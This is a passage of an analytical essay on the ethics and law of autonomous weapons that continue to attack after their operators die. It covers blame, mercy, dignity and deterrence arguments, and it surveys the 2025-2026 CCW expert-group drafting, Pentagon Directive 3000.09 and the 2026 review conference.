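A separate problem is that a dead operator cannot be tried, even when fully to blame. Suppose the team knew that refugees used the road and programmed the rooftop drone to attack anything that moved on it. The software followed its rule exactly and the team intended the result, so they are fully to blame.

An operator who dies before the weapon attacks is no less guilty, as the example of a time bomb shows. Someone hides a bomb in a railway station at noon, sets it to explode at six, and dies of a heart attack at five. The bomb kills ten people. Criminal law generally requires a guilty intention at the time of the act, but the result can come later, as when a poisoning victim takes weeks to die. The bomber had done everything needed for the killings by noon, and so is as guilty as if the heart attack had never happened.

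In 1939, Georg Elser, a German carpenter, lost control of a time bomb he had hidden in a pillar of the Munich beer hall where Hitler was to speak. He had set the timer days ahead, and border guards arrested him about half an hour before the bomb exploded. Hitler had left early, and the bomb killed eight people.

Elser was alive in custody and could still have warned the hall. Someone who sets something dangerous in motion normally has a duty to stop it or warn people for as long as they can. Death ends that duty, so an operator can be blamed only for what they did or failed to do while alive. If the team in the cellar marked an ammunition truck on an empty road and died before the ambulance arrived, they are not to blame for failing to abort. They could be to blame only if they should have foreseen the ambulance when they launched.

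A criminal case generally ends when the accused dies. Slobodan Milošević died in his cell in The Hague in March 2006, four years into his trial for war crimes, and the tribunal closed the case without a verdict. American federal courts usually erase a conviction if the defendant dies during an appeal, as a judge did in October 2006 for Kenneth Lay, the founder of the energy company Enron. Courts have occasionally condemned a dead person without knowing it. The Nuremberg tribunal sentenced Martin Bormann, Hitler's secretary, to death in 1946, although he had almost certainly died in Berlin the year before.

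Investigators can still establish what a dead operator did and publish their findings. This meets part of Sparrow's case for wanting someone to be responsible. He thinks that respect for the dead requires it, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. The truck driver's family can learn both from a report on the team in the cellar. But Sparrow's other main reason is that courts need to be able to prosecute war crimes, because conduct in war would be much worse otherwise, and they cannot prosecute a dead operator.

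The threat of prison may still deter operators in the triggered case, though it seems especially weak there because the weapon is meant to attack only when its operator is beyond punishment. Such weapons would often attack by mistake. In the earlier wartime example, about 20 out of every 21 silences came from operators who were still alive, and a prosecutor could charge them. The law can also deter operators while they are alive by making it a crime to arm such a device, even if it never attacks, much as many countries punish people for planting a bomb that never goes off.

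### Who is left to answer for it

A commander who ordered the team to arm the drone is responsible for that order, whatever happened to the team afterwards. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, commanders can also be criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to do what they could to prevent or punish them.

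The team's deaths presumably do not rule out such a case. In the case of Naser Orić, a Bosnian commander, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that prosecutors need not identify the people who committed a crime if they show that those people belonged to a unit under the commander's control. Heller uses this ruling to answer the worry that too many people help to build and use an autonomous weapon for anyone to find the guilty one. If a court can convict a commander without knowing the subordinate's name, it can probably also convict one whose subordinate is dead.

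This form of responsibility, however, requires a crime by the commander's subordinates. If the team did nothing wrong and an ambulance pulled up after they died, there is no such crime for the commander to answer for. A commander who could have stopped the strike and did not would be in a different position, because that failure would be the commander's own.

A weapon's designers are unusually important once its operator is dead, because the drone then does what someone decided it would do when it lost contact. Heller thinks a court could convict a programmer of aiding a war crime if the programmer knew that the software could not tell police uniforms from military ones and the officer who launched the weapon did not know this. By the same reasoning, engineers who knew that heavy rain cut the signal to the drone on the roof, and kept this from the team, would bear much of the blame for an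 attack on a rainy day. If they had told the team, most of the blame would move to the people who armed the drone anyway.

Everyone who survives has a reason to blame the dead operator, who cannot contradict them. Heller expects a weapon's records to show who gave which order. But a loitering munition destroys itself and any records on board, so the records survive only if it has already sent a copy elsewhere. The next best evidence may be the team's equipment, which is buried under the rubble of the cellar.

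The state can still be held responsible when all these people are dead, missing or innocent. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare and Additional Protocol I both make a state responsible for all acts of its armed forces, and require it to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. Nobody has to prove that a particular soldier had a guilty mind. In 1996, eight years after the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians on board, without accepting legal liability.

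Compensation is closer to Matthias's shared insurance than to punishment. It is also slow, and a government that has lost the war may have no money. Victims can expect even less from an armed group, which may dissolve when its leader dies.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This partly answers Sparrow's worry about unfairness, because that person would have volunteered. It would work badly if the volunteer was the operator, who might be dead by the time the weapon attacked. An army would need to attach the responsibility to a post, so that it passed to the next holder when the previous one died or retired. People might not want a post on those terms, and a court could hardly imprison the current holder for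 a weapon that a predecessor had launched.

### Should somebody be able to relent?

At Anzio in 1944, some British soldiers saw a German soldier so busy enjoying the spring weather that he had wandered into their line of fire. The law allowed them to kill him, but after arguing about it they decided to scare him away instead. Heller takes the story from the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who admires their decision. Several critics of autonomous weapons think that people should remain free to spare a target up to the moment of killing, which a dead operator can no longer do.

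The obvious reply is that a marksman who relents just after pulling the trigger cannot show mercy either, and hardly anyone thinks this makes rifles wrong. Heller adds that mercy plays little part in modern war anyway. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet cannot see anyone to pity, and in one set of figures from Vietnam, 90% of soldiers fired at the enemy in combat. Mercy also cannot protect people whom soldiers kill by mistake, and Heller cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq.

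Mercy can also endanger the soldiers who show it. The soldiers' sergeant at Anzio complained that the German they had spared would now tell his friends exactly where the British trenches were.

The comparison with a bullet works well for anything that arrives within seconds, because the marksman could see the target until he fired and had practically no time afterwards to reconsider. The comparison works less well for a drone with ten minutes of flight left, and badly for a Harpy with two hours, because the operator had a real chance to relent and then lost it.

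It also matters how the operator lost the chance to show mercy. The team that marked the truck had a working link and, until the enemy's shell killed them, could have spared the driver. The enemy can hardly accuse them of leaving no room for mercy, though the driver did nothing to deserve this. The drone on the roof is different because the team set it to attack once they could no longer change their minds, whereas a marksman at least decides with the target in view.

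### Does death by algorithm offend dignity?

The best-known form of the dignity argument comes from Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was the United Nations' expert on unlawful killings. In his 2013 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, he asked whether it was wrong in principle to let machines decide whom to kill. If so, no amount of technical skill could justify using them, as a summary by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013) explains. Heyns later wrote, in a passage that Heller quotes, that a human being should "decide afresh" each time force is used, because otherwise killing becomes a mechanical process that treats people as objects.

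Heyns (2017) also described autonomous weapons as moving people a further step away from the battlefield. Drone pilots are physically absent from the place where they kill, but people who activate an autonomous weapon are "psychologically" absent too, because the weapon uses force elsewhere and later. Like many campaigners, the philosopher Peter Asaro supports a ban. He holds that preserving human morality and dignity requires one, according to *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog.

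Under Heyns's test, the team that marked the truck made a fresh decision about it, and their deaths do not undo that decision. Nobody made such a decision about a truck that a drone found by searching. The dignity argument is therefore a reason to object to searching weapons, whether their operators are alive or dead. The operator's death strengthens the objection only where a living operator would have looked at each target before the attack.

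Heller replies that a machine only applies rules that people chose, so whenever it kills, a human has decided to kill. He also points out that, by the same argument, weapons and tactics that militaries have used for decades would be wrong. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, can seek out any submarine within its range, and soldiers often fire into an area because somebody may be hiding there. The people under a high-altitude bomber are as anonymous as the targets of a drone, and they cannot know whether a person or a program released the bomb. They might prefer a machine, which could be more accurate and would not kill out of racial hatred.

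*Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to a later article by Sparrow, similarly calls the moral distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons "illusory".

These comparisons show that critics are inconsistent if they accept the older weapons, but they could object to some of those too. *Crimes of dispassion* treats the history of organised killing as a warning. It argues that in colonial wars and genocides, people sorted their victims into categories and killed them dispassionately, through systems that spread responsibility thinly. That history gives little reason to accept a new weapon because it resembles older ways of killing by category. Heller himself accepts that nobody can refute the claim that a death is worse because a machine caused it. People either share that premise or they don't, but he thinks most would still choose the weapon that killed fewer civilians.

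His reply that a human has always made the decision is convincing when the weapon hits a truck that the team marked two minutes earlier. It is less convincing when the weapon kills a fisherman ten years after a war. Somebody chose the rule the weapon followed, but they chose it for a war that is over, and the government they chose it for no longer wants anyone killed.

### A threat that carries itself out

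The moral arguments so far concern the attack, but a device that retaliates automatically may never attack anyone, and its owner may have built it to save lives. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) asked whether it can be right to make a threat that it would be wrong to carry out.

The American philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. Its enemy would probably see through a bluff, so the country must really intend to retaliate. But if the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and save nobody. Kavka defines a "special deterrent situation" by four conditions. First, the defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people in order to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust act. Second, this intention would very probably deter the act. Third, the attack and the retaliation would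 both do very great harm, and the retaliation would do about as much as the attack, or less. Fourth, if the attack happened, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Most people accept that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. Kavka calls this the Wrongful Intentions Principle and argues that it fails for deterrence. Somebody who plans to murder a neighbour usually wants the neighbour dead, whereas a defender forms the intention to retaliate so that retaliation won't be needed. Kavka concludes that forming this intention is right if it will very probably prevent a catastrophe and very probably never lead to a killing, even though acting on it would be wrong.

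A good person, however, may be unable to sincerely intend to retaliate, because they know they would have conclusive reasons to hold back. They would have to make themselves worse first, for example by learning to value revenge above innocent lives. Kavka notes that strategists have considered handing control instead to a "retaliation-agent", either a vengeful person or a machine programmed to retaliate automatically.

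A machine lets leaders make a credible threat without corrupting themselves, but it also removes their chance to do the right thing and refuse to retaliate if deterrence fails. In Kavka's original case, the leader could still refuse, as Valery Yarynich hoped the officers in the Soviet bunker would. With a machine in charge, the only choice is whether to install it, so whoever installs it is responsible for the retaliation as well as the threat.

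Much of the paradox then goes away. A hard but more familiar question remains, which is whether preventing an attack justifies the risk of a massacre, and the answer depends on how well the device deters and how often it misfires. Kavka's argument covers retaliation for a real attack, but a machine may also attack because of a broken cable. The philosopher David Lewis agreed with Kavka about the paradox, but pointed out in *Devil's Bargains* that forming the intention may be wrong for other reasons, such as being too risky or unlikely to work. McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, also rejects the argument that nuclear deterrence is wrong because of the intention behind it, but believes there are strong moral arguments against deterrence. One can therefore accept Kavka's reasoning and still oppose an automatic device.

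Kavka's defence covers only threats that the enemy knows about, so it could not justify the Soviet system while Moscow kept it hidden. The defence does not cover the drone on the roof either, because the drone deters almost nobody. If the drone attacks an ammunition truck on an empty road, though, the attack may not be wrong in the first place.

### Can a dead person's order authorise killing?

Soldiers often carry out orders from commanders who have since died. If a captain tells her platoon to hold a bridge and is then killed, the order stands until another officer changes it, because she gave it as the holder of a post. Britain's submarine letters follow the same principle. A letter still counts if an attack kills the prime minister who wrote it, but not if its author has been voted out of office, even if they are still alive.

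An order to kill can therefore outlast the person who gave it, but in both examples living people receive it. The platoon can see whether refugees are crossing the bridge, must refuse a plainly unlawful order, and can face trial for what it does. The law treats dead people's wishes about property similarly. A living executor carries out the will, a court can refuse to enforce parts of it, and no will can authorise a murder. When a drone attacks after its team has died, no living person fills the executor's role.

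The age of an order to kill seems to make little moral difference by itself. Suppose a CAPTOR mine sinks an enemy submarine 60 days after the officer who laid it died. The war is still going on, and only enemy submarines pass the spot. Anyone who accepted the mine on the first day would probably accept it on the sixtieth. The arrival of the ambulance, however, could make the team's order wrong within a minute.

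The lack of a successor also does not seem enough by itself to make such a weapon wrong. Nobody was watching over the mine, but nothing happened that a successor would have needed to deal with. If an ambulance stops beside the truck and a second team takes over the drone and steers it away, the ambulance's arrival does no harm. The problem arises when circumstances change and nobody can respond. Time matters indirectly, because the longer a weapon stays active, the more likely such a change becomes.

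Suppose there is a 1% chance each day of a change that would make a sensible commander cancel the order. The chance that the order has become wrong is 1% after a day, about 26% after a month, 60% after three months and 97% after a year. If a successor checks the facts once a week and can switch the weapon off, the chance never rises above about 7%. A successor therefore does more good than a fresh order would, because a fresh order also becomes more likely to be wrong each day after its author loses contact.

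An order to kill plausibly keeps its authority after the person who gave it dies only if an army or government still supports it. While the war lasts, the team's superiors want enemy ammunition trucks destroyed, whoever marked them. After a peace treaty they no longer do, so a dead operator's order has no remaining authority, however carefully it was given. A stricter view, that killing always requires a living person who still wants it to happen, even if nothing has changed, is less plausible. It would make a shell wrongful if the gunner died while it was in the air, which few people would accept.

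### Blame and wrongness in the three cases

A weapon that continues an attack after its team has died raises few new moral problems if the team had marked the target and the flight is short. The order is minutes old, the army supports it, and the team could have called off the attack until the enemy killed them. If an ambulance arrives after their deaths, the weapon may kill its passengers without anyone being to blame, as could happen if the team had fired a shell. But someone is to blame if the army could easily have had a second team ready and neglected to do so.

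In the triggered case, the people who armed the weapon are clearly to blame, though it is uncertain whether they would be punished. They chose an attack that would start when nobody on their side could look at the road, reconsider or stand trial. That choice, more than the software that carries it out, is the main thing wrong with the weapon. The team could instead have the drone alert a second team when the signal stopped and wait for their approval, much as the American missile equipment looks for another human. This would meet most of the moral objections, but the operator's death would then no longer trigger an attack by itself.

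An abandoned weapon that keeps attacking is the hardest case to defend. Sparrow thinks anti-personnel mines are immoral partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies, and chance determines which civilians they kill. The same is true of a drone or seabed weapon that keeps finding targets after everyone has forgotten it. There may be plenty of blame, but it is spread among people who each did a little wrong, such as an engineer who fitted a battery that lasted for years, a commander who approved the weapon without an expiry date, and an officer who lost the map. The state can still pay the victims, if it still exists, but it would have done more for them by requiring the weapon to shut itself down after a fixed time, whether or not anyone remembered it.

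## What do governments require today, and where do they disagree?

No treaty yet requires a drone to shut itself down when nobody is left to control it. But by December 2025, the Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons, which meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, had provisionally agreed on a draft with a clause about switching such weapons off.

The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), lists measures that states "should ensure", a weaker phrase than "must". Under this draft, states should limit the types of target a weapon may attack, how long it operates, the area it covers and the number of attacks it makes by itself. They should prevent it from significantly changing its own mission without human involvement. They should also ensure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy,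 deactivate or neutralise itself.

After an operator's death, the limits would be the main constraint on the weapon, but the draft contains no figures for them. A state could let a weapon search for ten minutes or ten years and in either case would have set a limit. The ten-year weapon would probably violate another provision of the draft, which prohibits using a weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires.

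### What "and/or" permits

A state can satisfy the deactivation clause with a remote off switch, a device that automatically makes the weapon harmless, or both. Leaving the choice open is sensible because a missile that flies for four minutes hardly needs an off switch, and an air force would not want a reusable aircraft to blow itself up. But the draft offers the same choice for a weapon that lasts for years.

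Suppose the team in the cellar had sent its drone to search the valley for any truck before the shell killed them. The draft probably wouldn't cover the drone if they had marked one specific truck. A drone with an off switch and no self-destruct device would comply with the draft, but the switch would be useful only if a second team could reach it. A drone with no antenna would also comply if its fuse disarmed when the battery ran low, but nobody could call it off if an ambulance pulled up beside the truck.

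More troublingly, the drone on the roof could also comply with the draft. Its army could point out that the team can switch it off with the same radio that keeps it waiting, but this works only until the radio fails, which is when the drone attacks. A timer would be better, since a drone that shut down after 24 hours could not attack farmers who came back three weeks later. It could still attack on the first afternoon because somebody had dropped the control unit. Neither the off switch nor the timer fixes the main fault, which is that losing contact triggers the attack. A one-sentence ban on weapons starting an attack because they have lost contact would fix it, but the draft does not include one.

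The "or" in the CCW draft allows a weapon that can be disabled only by a remote signal, which is most dangerous if the weapon is abandoned. Suppose a navy lays a seabed weapon that shuts down when it receives a coded sound signal. The weapon complies on the day the navy lays it, but twenty years later the navy may have lost the code, or the country may no longer exist, and the weapon can still sink a ship. The draft does not require a device that would end this danger by disabling the weapon without anyone's help. It also sets no deadline, whereas existing CCW rules require scattered anti-personnel mines to be designed to self-destruct within 30 days, with a backup that deactivates them within 120 days.

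| | Remote switch only | Self-deactivation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Continuing case** (searching drone) | Helps if a second team can take over | Attack goes ahead; any drone that finds no target becomes harmless | A second team can stop it; otherwise it becomes harmless later |
| **Triggered case** | Fails when the link fails, which is when the attack starts | Attack remains possible until the timer runs out | Little better than the timer alone |
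| **Abandoned case** | Works only if someone remembers the weapon and has the code | Danger ends by itself, if the device works | Danger ends by itself, or sooner if someone recalls it |

A better clause would require every weapon that can wait or search to deactivate itself after a set time, and would also require a remote off switch for those that stay active for more than a few minutes. The triggered case would still need a separate rule.

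### The last week of drafting

The group's final session under its mandate ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one afternoon, shows how much governments still disagreed about these clauses.

China proposed that states developing such weapons should build in "appropriate" deactivation and self-destruction capabilities "as needed". The words "as needed" would let a state decide that a weapon needs neither, even though replacing "and/or" with "and" looks stricter. China explained that weapons and situations differ, and that some small weapons deactivate automatically when they lose their connection. Those weapons are fail-safe only because somebody designed them that way. The drones recovered around Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, so they could not be deactivated by losing a connection.

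China also wanted to delete the limits on duration and area and keep only the limit on types of target. It argued that the legality of an attack depends on principles such as distinction, which armies can meet in different ways in different battles. This is a fair point about an attack that somebody is watching, but when nobody is, the team's original judgement can go out of date unless the flight is short and the area small.

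The chair's latest wording dropped the limit on the number of attacks. Denmark welcomed this, while Nigeria, Norway and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted the limit back. Norway accepted that a broader phrase about the scale of the operation covered it, but thought that requiring new authorisation after a certain number of attacks was a very practical safeguard. If a drone with four missiles needs new approval after firing each one, and its operator dies after the first attack, it stops with three missiles unused unless someone takes over. Without the limit, it could fire all four. The limit makes no difference to a single loitering munition, which can attack only once.

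Governments also disagreed about whether the listed measures were mandatory. Israel wanted to introduce the list with the words "can include, where appropriate", and Canada said that the measures were not cumulative obligations. The ICRC regarded them as a minimum and warned that they would become meaningless if states could treat them as optional. It also pointed out that the clauses required little, since the wording on deactivation required that a user be able to switch the weapon off but didn't require anyone to do so.

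### Must people be able to intervene after launch?

Ireland proposed requiring that people remain able to act on their legal judgement "throughout the operation of the system". A dead operator cannot do this, so if states had accepted the proposal, an army could not have relied only on what its operators decided before take-off.

Singapore objected that this seemed to require constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where a missile arrives within seconds and nobody has time to intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon reaches a point after which people cannot call off the attack, and suggested deleting the words "throughout the operation of the system".

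Norway read the proposal differently. It argued that if the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon at that point. It suggested wording to cover cases "where reassessment is required by changing circumstances". On this reading, nobody has to watch the whole flight, but someone must be able to respond if circumstances change, for example if an ambulance appears.

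Pakistan objected to the chair's sentence, which allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly as long as they determined that the weapon's use would be lawful. It feared that a state could meet the whole requirement by making this determination in good faith before launch, whatever the weapon then did. Pakistan distinguished between care, a standard of conduct, and capacity, an ability to act. The team in the cellar may have taken every care, but they could no longer act once they were dead.

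Israel had the opposite worry, that even the chair's sentence might require a human determination for each use, which in its view the law does not require. It noted that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its settings, the mission plan and the decision to activate it, without supervising every stage.

Singapore's example is convincing for air defence and other attacks that last only seconds. It has little relevance to a Harpy, which can search for more than two hours, because an operator with a working link would have plenty of time to check an image and reject the attack. Governments would probably disagree less if the rule depended on how long a weapon stays active, but the drafts applied the same wording to both kinds of weapon.

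Finland observed that an autonomous weapon's software can abort an attack even after people have lost the ability to do so. This could save some lives after an operator's death. For example, a drone might detect the markings on an ambulance and turn away. But the software can respond only to changes that its designers thought of and its sensors can detect. It might miss a ceasefire, because the targets may look the same from the air.

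Ireland's wording referred to human beings in general, not to the person who launched the weapon, so it would not have banned weapons whose operators might die. A second team able to take over would have satisfied it, and in practice it would have required preparing for a handover. The ICRC took a similarly moderate view, saying that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly.

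### What survived

The group adopted its report by consensus on the evening of 4 September. Delegates discussed it a week later at a preparatory meeting for the CCW's review conference, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group's chair called the agreement "a monumental result". Austria also welcomed the text, but said that important paragraphs had been cut and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

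For the first time, the group agreed on what a lethal autonomous weapon is. Hours before the adoption, the chair explained that the description depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed for, according to a United Nations transcript. Suppose a pilot normally steers a drone, but its software can search for targets by itself if the signal fails. By the chair's reading, the drone appears to count as an autonomous weapon even while the pilot is flying it, and an army could not avoid the label by calling the search mode a backup.

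The report also recognises that complying with the law requires "control and human judgment". The United States had argued in 2025 that the earlier phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", was a new term and not a legal requirement, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Israel said during the September session that the order of the words mattered to it because "human judgment and control", read as a single idea, could suggest that someone has to keep controlling the weapon while it operates. According to Italy, the adopted text allows people to exercise control directly or indirectly. Governments that disagree about whether a drone may attack after its operator dies can therefore probably all keep citing the text.

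The losses are more relevant to weapons that outlast their operators. Brazil and the ICRC both said that the final text had failed to keep the ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit, which was the clause most likely to cover an abandoned weapon. The existing law against indiscriminate attacks still applies, but states missed a chance to specify how it applies to these weapons. References to predictability, reliability and traceability were also removed. Traceability would have been particularly useful to investigators when the operator, their main witness, was dead.

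Under the draft of December 2025, states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The chair removed this paragraph on 3 September. According to a United Nations transcript from that morning, he said that "shall" sounded too much like a treaty for some delegations, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. It is a significant loss because a rule about manufacture applies to the people who decide what the weapon does if its operator dies, when the operator can no longer follow a rule about use.

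Another clause, which would have kept a weapon from changing its mission without human authority, seems to have disappeared within hours of the adoption. Türkiye was still commenting on it that afternoon, saying it should not rule out autonomous functions within limits that a person had approved beforehand. A week later, Norway and France both listed the subject among the omissions from the final text. On Türkiye's reading, the clause would still have let a team approve in advance a switch from one marked truck to any truck in the valley. It would have mattered more for software that made such a change by itself.

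It is less clear whether the deactivation clause survived. At the preparatory meeting, delegates complained at length about other deletions but did not mention this clause, which suggests that some version of it remained. Norway also said that the text kept a number of basic measures for human control. But the ICRC said that the report mainly recalled general principles and did not give developers and users specific operational guidance, which suggests that the text did not tell them to fit an off switch. It is also unclear whether the limits on time and area survived.

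None of the elements is binding. Türkiye stated for the record that even the sentences with "must" only reflect obligations each state already has.

### What the Pentagon asks of its own weapons

The United States has more specific rules for its own forces in the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. The directive is an internal Pentagon policy, so other countries do not have to follow it and a later administration can change it.

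The clearest rule about lost contact in US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 covers semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. Designers must ensure that, if communications fail or degrade, these weapons attack only targets that an authorised operator has already selected. If a team selected a truck and then died, their drone could therefore finish its attack on that truck but could not look for another.

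The directive allows autonomous weapons to keep choosing targets while out of contact with their operators, but they must complete their attacks within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the attack or get further input from an operator. If the operator is dead and nobody has taken over, it can only end the attack. But a drone that the commander sent to search a valley for two hours may search for the full two hours if it stays within those limits, even if its operator dies in the first minute.

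The directive is therefore stricter about lost contact for weapons that do less by themselves. The main check on autonomous weapons comes much earlier. Senior officials must normally approve them before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Some weapons are exempt, including some supervised ones that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The reviewers can reject a weapon that searches for too long after losing contact, but they cannot know whether a particular unit will have a second team ready when it uses the weapon.

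The directive has no specific rule about weapons that attack because contact has ended. If the drone on the roof chose its own truck, it would count as autonomous and would normally need senior approval. If the team had instead selected a particular bridge in advance, an attack on it after their deaths would not obviously break the rule on lost communications, because an operator had already picked the target. The directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which might rule the drone out, depending on what level someone judged appropriate.

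The directive does not cover mines or cyber capabilities, the two kinds of weapon that people have most often abandoned. Other policies cover them. The directive would presumably not have applied to the CAPTOR seabed mine, although CAPTOR released its torpedo without anyone's approval.

In June 2026, the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed in September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished. No treaty requires the rule on lost communications, so the update could loosen it.

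### Who wants a treaty?

Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies to these weapons and that it saw no convincing arguments for further restrictions or prohibitions. It expects the weapons to reduce harm to civilians. Russia accepts that humans should control them, but wants each state to decide how. A state could then decide that human control may properly end at launch, and other states would have no agreed standard for objecting.

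At the preparatory meeting, the United States was more open to further rules of some kind, though it did not ask for a treaty. It praised the September report and asked for more time to work out how existing law applies, including when states should review modified weapons. It suggested a mandate of several years, more meetings each year and smaller expert groups. It also wanted states to voluntarily share information about their practices.

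Türkiye said more bluntly that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument or a basis for one, and that nothing in the report required constant direct human control.

Austria said humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons. It wanted states to use the September text as the basis for negotiating a protocol, an additional treaty under the CCW. It argued that more discussion without a clear aim would not settle the questions the group had left open.

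Singapore was among the governments in between. It shared the hope for binding rules but thought that a premature treaty would achieve little if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed out. This is a serious objection, since a treaty could hardly bind Russia if Russia refused to join. A treaty might still influence which weapons other countries buy and which ones companies can export. That also matters because the UN human rights office fears that armed groups and criminals will get hold of weapons that target people, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

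The ICRC wanted binding rules that went beyond the September text. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or are triggered by a person's presence. The ICRC could think of few realistic situations in which such a weapon would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. The ban would cover the drone on the roof if its software looked for people, but not if it looked only for trucks.

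The ICRC also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. As an example of what can go wrong, it described a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. This restriction would be especially useful after an operator's death, though it would not help once the war was over. A description such as "tank" stays accurate for much longer than "bus that the enemy is using", so a weapon that nobody can correct is less likely to hit something civilian.

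Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, would also ban weapons that target people and weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, and would regulate the rest. In *Box IV* (2026), its statement to the March session, the coalition asked delegates to turn the draft's recommendations on testing and review into legal requirements.

| | On human control | On a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Necessary, but each state decides how | Sees no need for new restrictions |
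| United States | People can exercise it partly through measures before use | Opposed binding rules in November, by Swiss accounts |
| Türkiye | No constant direct control | Opposed |
| Austria | Humans must always remain in control | Negotiate a protocol now |
| ICRC | People must control the effects of each attack | Negotiate one, with added bans |
| Stop Killer Robots | Ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control | Negotiate one, with bans and restrictions |

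### Two more years

The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and finished early on Saturday 21 November. Beforehand, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

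The conference did not agree to this. It gave the group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* cites a report by Swiss public radio and television that most countries supported binding rules but the United States and Russia opposed them. The conference's president said that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" instead.

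The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, Anews reported. She acknowledged that the UN secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

Most states supported negotiations but could not force them, because the CCW decides by consensus and a few governments can block what the others want. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 66 of the CCW's 128 parties. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to the ICRC's statement after the conference.

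The same rule made the September text so cautious, and it will apply to the next one. Russia, China, India, Israel and the United States could each insist on removing a clause they disliked. But all five accepted the final text, and a text they have accepted may influence their armed forces more than a treaty they refuse to sign.

The group met for ten days a year under its last mandate. At that pace, it would have 20 days before its new mandate ends in 2028 to agree on what autonomous weapons must do, including after their operators have died. Until then, a state that deployed the drone on the roof would have to obey the general law of war, but would break no international rule written specifically for autonomous weapons.
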